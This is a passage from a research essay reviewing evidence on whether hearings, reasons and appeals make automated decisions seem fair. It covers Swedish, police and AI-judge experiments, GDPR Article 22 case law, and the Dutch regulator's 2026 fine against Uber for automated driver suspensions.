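A ban on religious symbols applies to everyone in a municipality, whereas the company suspends one driver at a time. That difference could matter a good deal, and Esaiasson and colleagues limit their claim to policy decisions, acknowledging that most earlier research was about decisions on individuals. In *Realpolitik versus fair process*, Leung, Tong and Lind (2007) ran three studies of decisions that affected a whole group. The outcome influenced people's support for the decision more than perceived fairness did, while research on individual decisions had usually found the opposite. When people judged the authority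 that made the decision, though, fairness counted for more than the outcome, as it does in individual cases.

Most AI decisions are about one person, so this is a natural reply to the Swedish results. The older experiments give it some support. In Lind, Kanfer and Earley's experiment, even voice that came too late to affect the decision raised acceptance by around three times the typical effect of procedure in Sweden.

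But the reply is weaker than it looks. Leung and colleagues studied perceived fairness, which a company cannot set directly. Esaiasson and colleagues also point out that in many laboratory experiments on individual decisions, the outcome had a far larger effect than the procedure. Researchers tended to treat this result as a check that the experiment had worked and paid it little further attention.

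Esaiasson (2010), in *Will citizens take no for an answer*, had already studied a situation closer to the driver's. Two scenario experiments kept the decision unfavourable and varied how officials treated the people affected. Good conduct increased acceptance, but it mattered much less than whether people felt the officials had treated them fairly. So the gap between procedure and perception also appears when a single official deals with a member of the public.

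Later evidence doesn't settle the matter, because most of it again concerns public policy. Arnesen's *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* reports two survey experiments in which people accepted decisions much more readily when they got what they wanted, while having influence over the decision generally made no difference. *Matter of Life or Death*, a Finnish experiment with 1,243 people on a parliamentary decision about euthanasia, also found that the outcome mattered most, though involving experts and citizens helped. School-closure experiments by de Fine Licht, Esaiasson and colleagues gave more encouraging results for procedure. But all the participants read about a closure, so the experiments can't show how the effect of a good process compares with that of keeping the school open.

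That comparison may not be the most useful one for a deployer, which cannot clear fraudsters just to please them and should give an honest driver her account back because she is honest. Werner and Marien (2022), in *Process vs. Outcome*, argue that researchers should compare public participation with how governments decide now, not with an ideal. By the same reasoning, the company should compare drivers who lose after a hearing with drivers who lose without one. The Swedish and the older laboratory results together suggest a gain of perhaps 4 to 15 points on a 100-point scale. Neither set of experiments involved anything as serious as losing an income.

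### When voice backfires

People sometimes react worse to a process that lets them speak than to one that does not. Folger and colleagues described this frustration effect in the late 1970s, after experiments in which participants received an unfair share of a reward. Having a say usually made the result easier to bear. But when participants learned that their peers also thought the share was unfair, the benefit disappeared, and those who had spoken could be more resentful than those who had had no chance to.

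The frustration effect seems to be the exception. People generally give a decision-maker who listens the benefit of the doubt until they have a reason not to. They may notice that the decision-maker profits from the result, that hearings never change anything, or that others share their suspicions. A ride-hailing company could easily give drivers all of these reasons. It saves a bonus whenever it upholds a suspension, and drivers talk to one another online. If a driver spends an evening collecting evidence and then discovers that forty others got the same rejection within four minutes, she will probably wish the company had never asked for her side.

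Even sincere listening may not convince people who lose that they were heard. Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson (2016), in *Responsiveness Beyond Policy Satisfaction*, asked Swedish adults to imagine a decision on whether to let more immigrants stay permanently. In some versions the politicians decided without much public debate. In others they followed the debate closely, or followed it and also explained their own views. Listening and explaining increased acceptance if people believed the politicians had paid attention, but people who disliked the decision were much less likely to believe this. The same bias appeared among residents followed through a real local dispute. If the company wants a losing driver to believe that someone read her appeal, it will probably have to prove it, for instance by answering what she wrote about the clinic.

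Procedure also has less influence on people who feel strongly that one outcome is right. The psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues argue that perceived fairness matters little to people with strong moral convictions about the result, although Tyler and a co-author have disputed this. In Esaiasson's experiments, people who believed they had a moral right to a favourable decision were less likely to accept a refusal, regardless of how officials treated them.

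In one experiment from *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy*, 517 people read about a man the police penalised for handing out fliers in a park without a permit. The fliers either discouraged littering or defended people's freedom to litter, and the police had a reputation for either fair or unfair procedures. Across the paper's experiments, people who morally agreed with the punished act thought the police were less legitimate and were less willing to obey the law.

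The dialysis driver knows that she did nothing wrong, so a courteous hearing that upholds her suspension is unlikely to reconcile her to it. This can help to correct errors, because people who are certain that the company has wronged them may go on objecting. But certainty is a poor guide to who is right. Some guilty drivers will feel just as indignant, and a rejected loan applicant who cannot see how the bank calculated a credit score may have no opinion on whether it is right, even when it is wrong. Such an applicant is probably much easier to pacify.

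### Trials with the police

Policing offers some of the best causal evidence from outside the laboratory. The hope is that if officers are respectful and neutral, and let people explain themselves, the public will see the police as more legitimate and be more likely to obey the law. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, reviewed the research and found a lack of evidence that fair treatment causes people to obey the law, though the two are associated. Besides noting the shortage of experiments, they suggest that a few polite conversations may not change much, because people form their opinions of the police over a lifetime, from family, community and history as well as their own encounters. *The limits of procedural justice* similarly concludes that three decades of research have produced little evidence that deliberate efforts at fair policing substantially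 increase cooperation.

Researchers have also run randomised trials, with mixed results. Mazerolle, Bennet and colleagues (2012), in *Procedural Justice, Encounters and Citizen Perceptions of Police*, tested fair treatment during routine police encounters in Queensland, Australia, and reported better attitudes towards the police. Scottish police then tried something similar during a road safety campaign in the winter of 2013–14, when officers who stopped drivers worked from a checklist of key messages. *Enhancing Public Trust and Police Legitimacy* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2015) calls this the first large-scale randomised trial of procedural justice in British policing.

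MacQueen and Bradford's *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters* reports that the checklist backfired, making drivers think the stops were less fair and leaving them less satisfied. It had no significant effect on their trust in the police or on how legitimate they thought the police were. Their paper *The Scottish Community Engagement Trial* notes that opinions of the police were already fairly high, and that the trial ran into problems with police culture and with how fairly the organisation treated its own staff. It also stresses how hard it is to separate an intervention from the organisation that delivers it. A company that adds a paragraph of standard sympathy to its suspension notices may get a similar result.

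More intensive training worked better in three American cities. In *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) trained officers who patrolled high-crime areas and compared them with officers who had not taken the course. The trained officers treated people more fairly and made many fewer arrests. Residents in their areas were less likely to think that the police harassed people or used unnecessary force, and recorded crime fell by 14 per cent relative to the other areas. Yet there was no significant difference in how procedurally fair or legitimate residents thought the police were, although fairer treatment was supposed to produce its benefits by improving those opinions.

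Written scenarios tend to produce clearer effects than trials do. In *‘I can see that it’s bad for them’*, about 300 people read a description of either fair or unfair police conduct. Average trust in the police was 3.70 among those who read the fair version and 3.01 among those who read the unfair one. Such scenarios compare good behaviour with openly bad behaviour, whereas a trial usually compares ordinary behaviour with something a little better. A company that already has a decent appeals process should expect modest gains, if any, from improving it.

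### False fairness

In the 1980s the psychologist Ronald Cohen warned that if a procedure reliably made people accept bad outcomes, employers could use it against their own workers. A manager who lets employees speak but keeps control of the decision may persuade them to accept an arrangement that still mainly benefits the manager. The ride-hailing company both hears the appeal and keeps the bonus, whereas judges do not usually gain from their verdicts. MacCoun's warning about manipulation and exploitation extends the objection well beyond the workplace.

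This objection is hard to reconcile with the Swedish results. If procedure has little effect on acceptance, a company cannot use it to pacify many of the people it has wronged. Esaiasson and colleagues cite MacCoun's warning as an example of the strong claims they doubt. But even a small effect can do harm when it applies to many people. If the company wrongly suspends 10,000 drivers a year, a drop of five percentage points in the share who object leaves another 500 wrongful suspensions unchallenged. The drivers who no longer object are likely to be those who were never sure what the company had counted against them.

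None of this justifies treating people coldly. Nagin and Telep, though sceptical, argue that fair treatment has social value whether or not it reduces crime, and much the same is true of a driver's right to a civil answer. However, *The limits of procedural justice* argues that tactics that win compliance need moral and legal scrutiny as well as evidence that they work. For the company, that would mean asking whether the drivers who accept their suspensions should accept them.

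Ratings of perceived fairness don't show whether appeals correct mistakes, so they cannot be the measure of a good appeals process. Because winners think better of a procedure than losers do, the company could raise its ratings by reopening accounts at random, including those of fraudsters. Ratings can also fail to reflect real improvements, as they did in the American police trial. To learn whether its appeals correct mistakes, the company has to check its decisions against the facts, including decisions that nobody appealed. Ratings are still worth collecting because drivers who think the process is rigged may never use it.

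## What experiments with AI decision-makers have found

In nearly all of the research so far, the authority was a person or a group of people. Software took away the ride-hailing driver's account, and the older theories differ on how much that matters. If people value a hearing as a sign of their standing, a hearing by software should do little for them, since software has no opinion of anyone's standing. Software might do just as well as a person, though, if people value a hearing as a way to present evidence.

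People also don't treat computers entirely as objects, even though they know that computers are objects. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) describes research in which people rated a computer more favorably when that computer asked for the rating than when another person did. This made it hard to predict how people would react to a hearing or an appeal when an AI system makes the decision.

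### Human and AI judges

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments on whether Americans see an AI judge as less fair than a human one. Both used vignettes, short written scenarios whose details varied randomly between participants. In September 2020, 1,710 people read about John Smith, and the decision in his case always went against him. Depending on the version, he was refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, denied bail on a drugs charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. Either a human or an algorithm made the decision, with or without a hearing. The reasoning was either easy to follow, like a flowchart, or too complex to describe in simple terms. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

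Ratings were 0.47 points lower when an algorithm decided. A hearing raised them by 0.30 points and easily understood reasoning by 0.31. In March 2021 the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail case. Ratings were 0.58 points lower with an algorithm, and rose by 0.29 with a hearing and 0.30 with easily understood reasoning. Surprisingly, the first experiment found no clear evidence that the gap was larger for a prison sentence, which calls for moral judgment, than for a smudged camera lens.

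To explain the gap, Chen and colleagues also asked participants about other aspects of the judge and the hearing. Beliefs about how often the judge was right accounted for 29 per cent of the gap, and beliefs about whether the judge considered all the relevant facts accounted for 27 per cent. Beliefs about whether the judge understood John's perspective accounted for 12 per cent, and beliefs about whether John had a good chance to speak accounted for only 2 per cent. These percentages depend on the strong assumption that nothing else influenced both these beliefs and the fairness ratings, apart from the attitudes the researchers adjusted for.

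If they are roughly right, people mainly worry that an AI judge will make mistakes or miss something, even though the vignettes described both kinds of judge as highly accurate. The driver's case shows why this worry is reasonable, since the software had no information about the dialysis clinic. But a company could address the worry if it had evidence that its system rarely makes such errors.

People often rate human decisions as fairer than automated ones, but not always. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, list studies in which people preferred automated decisions in traffic control, law enforcement and university admissions. Their own experiment in Germany found the usual gap in favor of human decisions, about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. One of its three cases was a university admission, so studies can disagree even about the same kind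 of decision.

### A hearing before a machine

In the version with an AI judge and a hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm, which could also evaluate his credibility and emotions. A hearing made both the human judge and the AI judge seem fairer, and Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in the size of the effect.

In the first experiment, a hearing raised perceived fairness by 0.47 points with a human judge and by 0.13 with an AI judge. In the second, the gains were 0.36 and 0.23. Neither difference between the judges was statistically significant, and the second experiment was large enough to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as big as the first one's. A hearing before an AI probably does make a decision seem fairer, but perhaps by less than a hearing before a person, since the gain was smaller for the AI judge in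 both experiments.

Chen and colleagues suggest that better procedures could make up for the use of an AI judge, which they call "algorithmic offsetting". In the bail experiment, participants rated an AI judge 0.58 points less fair than a human judge, but a hearing and understandable reasoning together raised ratings by about the same amount. An AI judge with both features was therefore rated about as fair as a human judge with neither. This could matter where hearings before people are too expensive to offer. However, the comparison is between a good AI procedure and a poor human one. When the procedures were the same, participants still rated the AI judge about half a point lower.

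The experiment may also overstate what a hearing adds. Participants in the group without a hearing read that John could not present his case in person, and what a hearing would have allowed him to do. Hildreth and colleagues' second contest suggested that missing a chance to speak bothers people more when someone has told them about it. A company that had never mentioned hearings might therefore gain less by introducing them. But about a fifth of participants could not correctly recall whether John had a hearing, which would make the hearing's effect look smaller than it was.

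### Reasons about the person's own case

Henning and Langenbach studied written reasons, which are easier to provide than a hearing. They showed 4,250 people in Germany official notices about three requests: an asylum seeker's transfer to a centre near his sister, a bilingual daycare place, and admission to a master's degree in psychology. Some notices had an official's signature, while others stated that the decision was fully automated, and the reasons given also varied. Participants rated the fairness of the decision and of the applicant's treatment on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged the two.

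The table shows how many points each kind of reason added, compared with a notice that gave no reason.

| Reason in the notice | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that the decision followed the applicable regulations | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| The general rule | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| The general rule, and what would have changed the result | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| The general rule, and why this request failed | 0.82 | 1.22 |

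Reasons about the applicant's own case helped most, and they helped automated decisions more than human ones, narrowing the gap between the two from at least 0.47 points to about 0.2. The gap remained clear in the daycare case but was no longer statistically significant in the other two.

The first row of the table is less reassuring. The decision seemed fairer when it included a sentence saying that the authority had followed the regulations, even though this gave applicants no information, since authorities always have to follow them. Deployers could use similar sentences to make their decisions seem fairer with almost no effort.

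The difference between the last two rows matters for appeals. In the daycare case, one notice told the mother that she might have received an offer if she had considered centres further from home, and the other told her that her chosen centres had no places. Only the second notice gives her something to dispute, for example if she knows that a place has just become free. Participants preferred it in this case, but across all three cases they rated the two kinds of reason about equally fair.

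The ratings are somewhat ambiguous, because a notice that no places are left may convince people that the refusal was correct as well as that the authority treated the mother properly. The two fairness ratings were so closely related that the experiment cannot clearly separate these effects. The researchers also wrote the reasons themselves, in a simplified form that would suit either an official or a machine. Software that writes its own reasons may give worse ones, or convincing ones that are false.

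### The offer of an appeal

People can be given both a hearing and a reason as part of the original decision. Fewer experiments have examined appeals against AI decisions, and their results seem at first to conflict.

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, gave 267 people a story about Kim, whose online loan application a bank had rejected. One group read that Kim could not contest the decision because of time constraints. Another read that Kim could object and send further information, and the same system would then reconsider the application. A third read that Kim could ask a new human reviewer to make a fresh decision from the original information. The researchers also varied whether the bank explained the rejection, whether an employee checked decisions when the algorithm's confidence was low, and whether the loan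 was for a house or a holiday.

Both kinds of appeal made the procedure seem fairer. The appeal accounted for 14 per cent of the variation in procedural fairness ratings that the other factors did not explain (partial eta squared = 0.14), which is a large effect by the usual conventions. The effect did not depend noticeably on the size of the stakes or on whether the bank explained its decision.

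The employee's checks, by contrast, made no detectable difference. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one. Participants who read about the employee thought the process was slightly less consistent and more biased. Other studies have found that human oversight makes automated decisions seem fairer, so Yurrita and colleagues' result may depend on the limited role they gave the employee. Someone who checks only low-confidence decisions will not catch the algorithm's high-confidence mistakes, and the fraud software's decision about the driver may have been a high-confidence one.

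The effect of the appeal was partly due to how the researchers measured fairness. They averaged the answers to seven questions, including one about whether the decision could be corrected. The effect was by far the largest on that question, which people who have just read about an appeal will naturally answer more positively. Answers about voice also improved, but even with an appeal, participants tended to disagree that Kim had a voice. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average was −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 when Kim could object and add information, and −0.65 when a new person would decide.

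Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, looked at a wider range of decisions. They ran nine surveys in the United States, with 384 to 538 people in each, and every participant read 20 to 30 short vignettes. In the vignettes, a computer program chose advertisements or songs, removed videos, hired workers, or decided which insurance claims to pay. Some vignettes added a safeguard, such as an external audit or an appeal to a review board. Participants used a slider from −100 to 100 to show how far they agreed that each decision was legitimate.

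When the outcome was bad, the average rating was −4 with no mention of a safeguard and 18 with an appeal. When the outcome was good, an appeal made hardly any difference (33 without, 36 with). This fits the older finding that procedure matters most to people who lose. However, the 22-point improvement comes from comparing two separate surveys, one of which never mentioned safeguards. Within the survey that varied both outcomes and safeguards, ratings averaged over good and bad outcomes were about 8 points higher with an appeal than with only a notice that a computer had made the decision. Ratings were no higher with a professional overseeing the program than with the notice.

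*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment on unwelcome moderation decisions by a social media platform. The experiment tested several forms of appeal, and none of them made the decisions seem fairer.

The difference most likely arose because appeals in this experiment could not succeed. In the other two studies, participants read that somebody could appeal but not how the appeal turned out, so they could imagine a careful reviewer and a good result. The driver may do the same when she first finds a link to an appeal form in the company's message, but a week later her opinion will probably depend on what happened to her appeal. If this explanation is right, the positive results show only how people respond to being offered an appeal, and a company whose appeals rarely succeed should not expect the benefit to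 last.

But even an appeal that could not succeed might have had some value. In Lind, Kanfer and Earley's experiment, students who spoke too late to change anything still thought the procedure was fairer than students who never spoke did. The results may differ because those students spoke to an experimenter who seemed to listen, while users who appeal to a platform have little reason to think anybody is listening. Moderation may also be a harder case than lending, because people often disagree with the rules themselves. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving everyone the same appeal and varying whether it succeeded and who answered it.

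### Appeals against a bad rule

In some of Martin and Waldman's vignettes, the program had partly relied on a factor it should not have used, either the day of the week, which is arbitrary, or the person's race and ethnicity. In one comparison, an appeal raised the average rating from −22 to −13 when the program had used the day of the week. When it had used race, the rating rose only from −34 to −32, which was not a statistically significant change.

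In vignettes that also stated the outcome, the option to appeal raised legitimacy ratings slightly even when the program had used race, from −44 to −33 for bad outcomes and from −34 to −25 for good ones. People still thought these decisions were clearly illegitimate, even when the person got what they wanted and could have appealed.

This is a sensible reaction, since winning an appeal would normally leave the discrimination in place for everyone else. It also suggests that companies can't use appeals to make every decision acceptable. Martin and Waldman conclude that lawmakers should consider limiting what algorithms may use, and not rely only on procedural safeguards.

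But that limit depends on people knowing what information the program used. Participants knew because the vignette told them. The driver's message gives only "suspected fraud" as the reason, so she couldn't tell whether the software had counted her neighbourhood or surname against her. Offering an appeal might then make a discriminatory system look more legitimate, as it does for an ordinary one.

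### What kind of review people want

The loan experiment also compared two kinds of review, similar to designs that Lyons and colleagues had studied before. One let Kim add information but kept the same decision-maker, while the other brought in a new person but allowed no new information. Participants' ratings of overall procedural fairness did not differ significantly between the two. Exploratory results suggested that participants considered the new human reviewer more ethical, whether or not a person had helped oversee the first decision.

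The driver would have reason to dislike both appeals. A new reviewer who sees only the company's records will find the same eleven short trips with the same passenger and may well reach the same conclusion. If the driver can send in the clinic's address but the same fraud software reconsiders the case, the software may have no way to use it. She needs to add information *and* have it go to someone who can understand it. The fairness ratings don't reflect this because participants judged how the appeals sounded, not how well they would work.

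In their comments, 75 of the 267 participants wanted more human involvement than the story described, and 47 wanted Kim to be able to discuss the decision with someone. But 47 praised the speed of a process without people in it, and 44 reflected on the advantages and disadvantages of treating everyone in a standardised way. A human reviewer who makes exceptions for dialysis patients provides the flexibility that some participants wanted, but somewhat reduces the speed and consistency that others valued.

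*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct evidence on who people think should decide. The researchers showed American Facebook users decisions about posts and told them that each came from a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of other users. They assigned these descriptions at random, so the same kinds of decisions appeared under all four.

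Participants saw expert panels as the most legitimate. On a scale spanning 20 points, panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 higher than juries, and both differences were statistically significant. Scores for algorithms and paid contractors did not clearly differ. The researchers had expected juries to do best because they are democratic, but many participants thought that other users would impose their own opinions or had not been vetted enough.

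About half of the participants chose the algorithm as the most impartial of the four, mostly because it had no beliefs or agenda. But 34 per cent named it the least trustworthy, while 30 per cent named it the most trustworthy. Those who distrusted it mainly said that it lacked human understanding or performed badly. So people can believe that a machine is neutral and still not want it to make the final decision, which may be why replacing a contractor with an algorithm made so little difference.

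### The weight of the outcome

Pan and colleagues also measured how far people agreed with each decision. Moving from complete disagreement to complete agreement raised legitimacy ratings by about 7.4 points out of 20, roughly four times the difference between an expert panel and an algorithm. None of the four processes clearly reduced the effect of disagreement. People rated the expert panel as more legitimate on average, but those who disliked its decisions marked it down about as much as they did the other processes.

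The outcome also mattered in Martin and Waldman's surveys, though less for serious decisions. For advertisements and songs, the average legitimacy rating was 50 after a good outcome and −9 after a bad one. For hiring and insurance, it was 23 and −3. People may expect a computer to get a playlist right and be annoyed when it fails. With jobs and insurance claims, many seem to doubt that a program should decide at all, even when it decides in someone's favour.

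The next table converts the main results to a common scale from 0 to 100. The comparison is rough because some studies measured fairness and others measured legitimacy.

| Comparison | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| AI judge instead of a human judge (Chen and colleagues, bail case) | −10 |
| Hearing instead of no hearing (Chen and colleagues, bail case) | +5 |
| Empty reason instead of none, automated decision (Henning and Langenbach) | +5 |
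| Reason why this request failed instead of none, automated decision (Henning and Langenbach) | +20 |
| Appeal instead of a bare notice that a computer decided (Martin and Waldman) | +4 |
| Appeal instead of no mention of safeguards, bad outcomes only (Martin and Waldman) | +11 |
| Good outcome instead of a bad one (Martin and Waldman) | +19 |
| Expert panel instead of an algorithm (Pan and colleagues) | +9 |
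| Complete agreement instead of complete disagreement (Pan and colleagues) | +37 |

Most changes to the procedure have an effect of between 4 and 11 points, and the outcome has a considerably larger one. Good reasons have more effect than other changes to the procedure, though part of that effect may come from persuading people that the outcome was right. People respond to hearings, reasons and appeals in much the same way whether a machine or a human authority decides, but they start with a lower opinion of the process when a machine does.

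The effects on acceptance are probably smaller. If each extra point of perceived fairness goes with about 0.4 points of acceptance, as in Esaiasson and colleagues' Swedish experiments, a hearing before an AI judge would raise acceptance by about 2 points out of 100, and a good reason by about 8. These figures are rough estimates because they combine studies from different countries and about different decisions.

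### Imagined losses and changing attitudes

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who had lost nothing. They read about John, Kim or a mother looking for daycare and judged the process as bystanders. Yurrita and colleagues chose a fictional applicant to reduce the effect of a personal win or loss on the ratings. That makes the effect of the procedure easier to see, but it leaves out the loss of income, which matters most to the driver.

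Bystanders' opinions still matter because voters, customers and future drivers can affect whether a company or a government is able to use AI in this way. But those opinions are a poor guide to what affected people will do. None of these experiments followed people who had suffered a real loss to see whether they accepted it or appealed. The offer of an appeal might encourage people to object, or it might reassure them so much that they don't, and the ratings don't show which.

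A ride-hailing company could fairly easily test whether a kinder or fuller suspension notice mainly discourages guilty drivers from appealing or also discourages innocent ones. It could randomly vary the wording of its notices, count how many drivers in each group appeal, and investigate a sample of the suspensions in each group, including those that nobody disputed.

Attitudes to AI may also have changed since the experiments. Chen and colleagues collected their data in 2020 and 2021, before most people had used a chatbot. They described their AI judge in a few sentences about statistical and machine-learning techniques, and its hearing consisted of transcribing John's speech. A language model can now ask a driver why she carried the same passenger eleven times, and respond to her answer. She might feel better heard than participants in 2020 would have expected, or she might find sympathy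 from software insulting.

Chen and colleagues expected the gap between human and AI judges to shrink, and perhaps reverse, as algorithms proved more accurate. This is plausible if doubts about accuracy are the main cause. The smaller gap in the later German experiment doesn't confirm it, however, because the country, the decisions and the fairness measure all differed. Familiarity with AI could also widen the gap. People who use AI every day see it do impressive things but also make confident-sounding mistakes, and they may be less willing to let it decide about their own jobs or accounts without a person to appeal to.

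## Legal rights to contest automated decisions

European law already gives many people the right to appeal to a person when software decides against them. This right comes mainly from Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. Newer laws in the EU, Britain, Colorado and California copy parts of it, add to it or take a different approach. Under several of these laws, people have fewer rights if a person properly considered their case before the decision, as when someone at a company reviews a driver's case before suspending her.

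### What Article 22 requires

Article 22 gives people a right not to face decisions "based solely on automated processing" if these decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. A company may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must provide the safeguards. To act lawfully, the ride-hailing company must therefore either have an employee properly consider the driver's case before suspending her, or show that an exception applies and give her access to a human afterwards.

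The GDPR also requires the company to tell drivers that it makes automated decisions of this kind, and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Drivers can ask for the same information later. They can also complain to a regulator, go to court and claim compensation.

However, the law leaves most of the design of the appeal process to the company. Article 22 does not specify who should hear a challenge, what evidence that person must consider, or how soon the company must reopen the account of a driver who turns out to be right. The GDPR generally gives a company one month to answer a request, which it can extend in complex cases, and the driver may have no income during that time.

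### Two rulings on credit scores

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted these rights broadly in two cases about credit. The first, decided in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a score and that the lender had made the decision.

The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Had the Court ruled otherwise, the applicant could not have obtained an explanation from anyone, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not have had to. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the affected person invokes it.

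The ruling could matter to the driver if her company bought its fraud scores from another firm and nearly always followed them. The other firm might then be making the decision, even if an employee of the ride-hailing company formally approved it. But the Court did not define how heavily a company must rely on the scores. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal, so it is less clear whether the ruling would apply if a company followed its scores in 80 per cent of cases.

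The second ruling, from February 2025, concerned a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month. The phone company refused the customer because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's finances inadequate. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A mathematical formula would not be enough, because the customer has to be able to understand the explanation. If the agency thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the information to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

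The Court linked the explanation to contesting because people cannot use their rights under Article 22 if they don't know how the decision was made. However, it suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that this kind of counterfactual gives people good grounds for a challenge. The driver could receive a lawful explanation and still not know what to argue.

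### The Uber case

The most expensive test of Article 22 so far began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained about Uber to the French data protection regulator, the CNIL. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint represented more than 170 drivers and passed to the Dutch regulator, the AP, because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. It had already led to fines of €10 million for failing to inform drivers and €290 million for sending personal data outside the EU.

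In August 2026 the AP fined Uber another €824,990,000. A summary from the board that coordinates Europe's data protection regulators, EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, puts the number of drivers at 171 and dates the events to between 2018 and 2022. The AP found two breaches:

- Uber made fully automated decisions about drivers. Its software temporarily deactivated accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low.
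- Uber did not give drivers enough information about this automated decision-making.

The suspicions of fraud were much like the one against the dialysis driver. *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report by Sterling, gives the examples of drivers who seemed to have taken detours to raise the fare, or to have accepted trips they did not intend to complete. A driver might take a detour to cheat a passenger or to avoid a closed road, and the software acted without anyone asking about the reason.

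Uber "strongly" disagrees with the decision. It told Reuters that its policies include human review and a chance to dispute suspensions, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) reports the last point differently, saying that Uber no longer deactivates accounts permanently by automated means alone, which would suggest that it once did. The AP accepts that the violations have stopped.

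Uber also called the fine disproportionate because so few drivers were affected, and said it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one reason for deactivation, and leaves out everyone suspended on suspicion of fraud, so it gives little indication of the total, which the AP has not published. The AP in any case based the fine on Uber's turnover. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) calculates that the fine is about 46 per cent of the legal maximum of 4 per cent of annual worldwide turnover.

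Both breaches concern how Uber made its decisions, so the fine is not evidence of how often the software was wrong. Uber would have broken the same rule even if every driver it suspended had been cheating.

The fine is not much of a remedy for the drivers either, since they receive none of the money. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. Uber has appealed, and six years after the complaint no court has made a final decision. Such appeals are common. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis in which close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far had been annulled or was under challenge.

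### When a human is only a token

The AP could reach its finding fairly easily because, in the CNIL's words, there was a "complete absence of human intervention". Most companies can avoid such a finding by having an employee approve each suspension. If the employee really considers the case, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the driver loses her right under Article 22 to contest it. She can still ask for her data, have errors in it corrected and complain to the regulator, but the company does not have to hear her appeal. An employee who considers a case carefully can still get it wrong, especially if they don't know about the dialysis clinic.

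A decision still falls under Article 22 when an employee merely clicks "confirm". *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that the researcher Ben Wagner named this "quasi-automation" in 2019 and warned that rules written for fully automated decisions might not cover it. The protection Article 22 gives therefore depends largely on how courts and regulators identify token human involvement.

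Under EU guidelines on Article 22, summarised in Dutch lecture slides by Zwenne (2022), human involvement must be more than symbolic. A decision is not solely automated if the software only makes a recommendation and a person reviews it, taking other factors into account. The guidelines also say the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision. A reviewer who sees only the record of eleven trips and the fraud score would need more information to meet this test, for example from telephoning the driver.

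Dutch courts applied this test to Uber before the AP did, and they disagreed about the result. In February 2021 the Amsterdam District Court held that Uber had made automated decisions about drivers, in a case Uber did not defend. In March, after hearing Uber's side in another case, the same court accepted that a specialist team had investigated the suspected fraud, so Article 22 did not apply. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding in April 2023, deciding that the human role was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what its reviewers knew or were qualified to do. This reasoning helps drivers, who cannot see what happens inside the company and would struggle to prove that nobody read their file.

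The AP's 2025 draft guidance requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule the software and to use it when a case calls for it. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) offers companies a similar checklist, though it is practical advice from a training firm and has no legal force. According to Hennis, the reviewer should be able to disagree with the system, know why it flagged a particular person, and have the time, training and standing to object. The reviewer should also disagree often enough to show the option is real.

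A reviewer who never overrules the software in a small sample of cases may still be checking each one. Suppose the fraud software is right in 99 of every 100 cases, and a perfect reviewer overrules it only when it is wrong. This reviewer has about a 60 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of approving 50 suspensions in a row. A reviewer who never opens a file will also approve all 50. Regulators would therefore have to look at many more cases, or at other evidence, such as how long each review took and which records the reviewer opened. Even sincere reviewers who satisfy the law may miss many errors.

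### Rights when a human takes part

For people who work through apps, the EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers decisions that software makes *or supports*, so a company cannot avoid most of its duties by adding a human reviewer. The directive also requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account.

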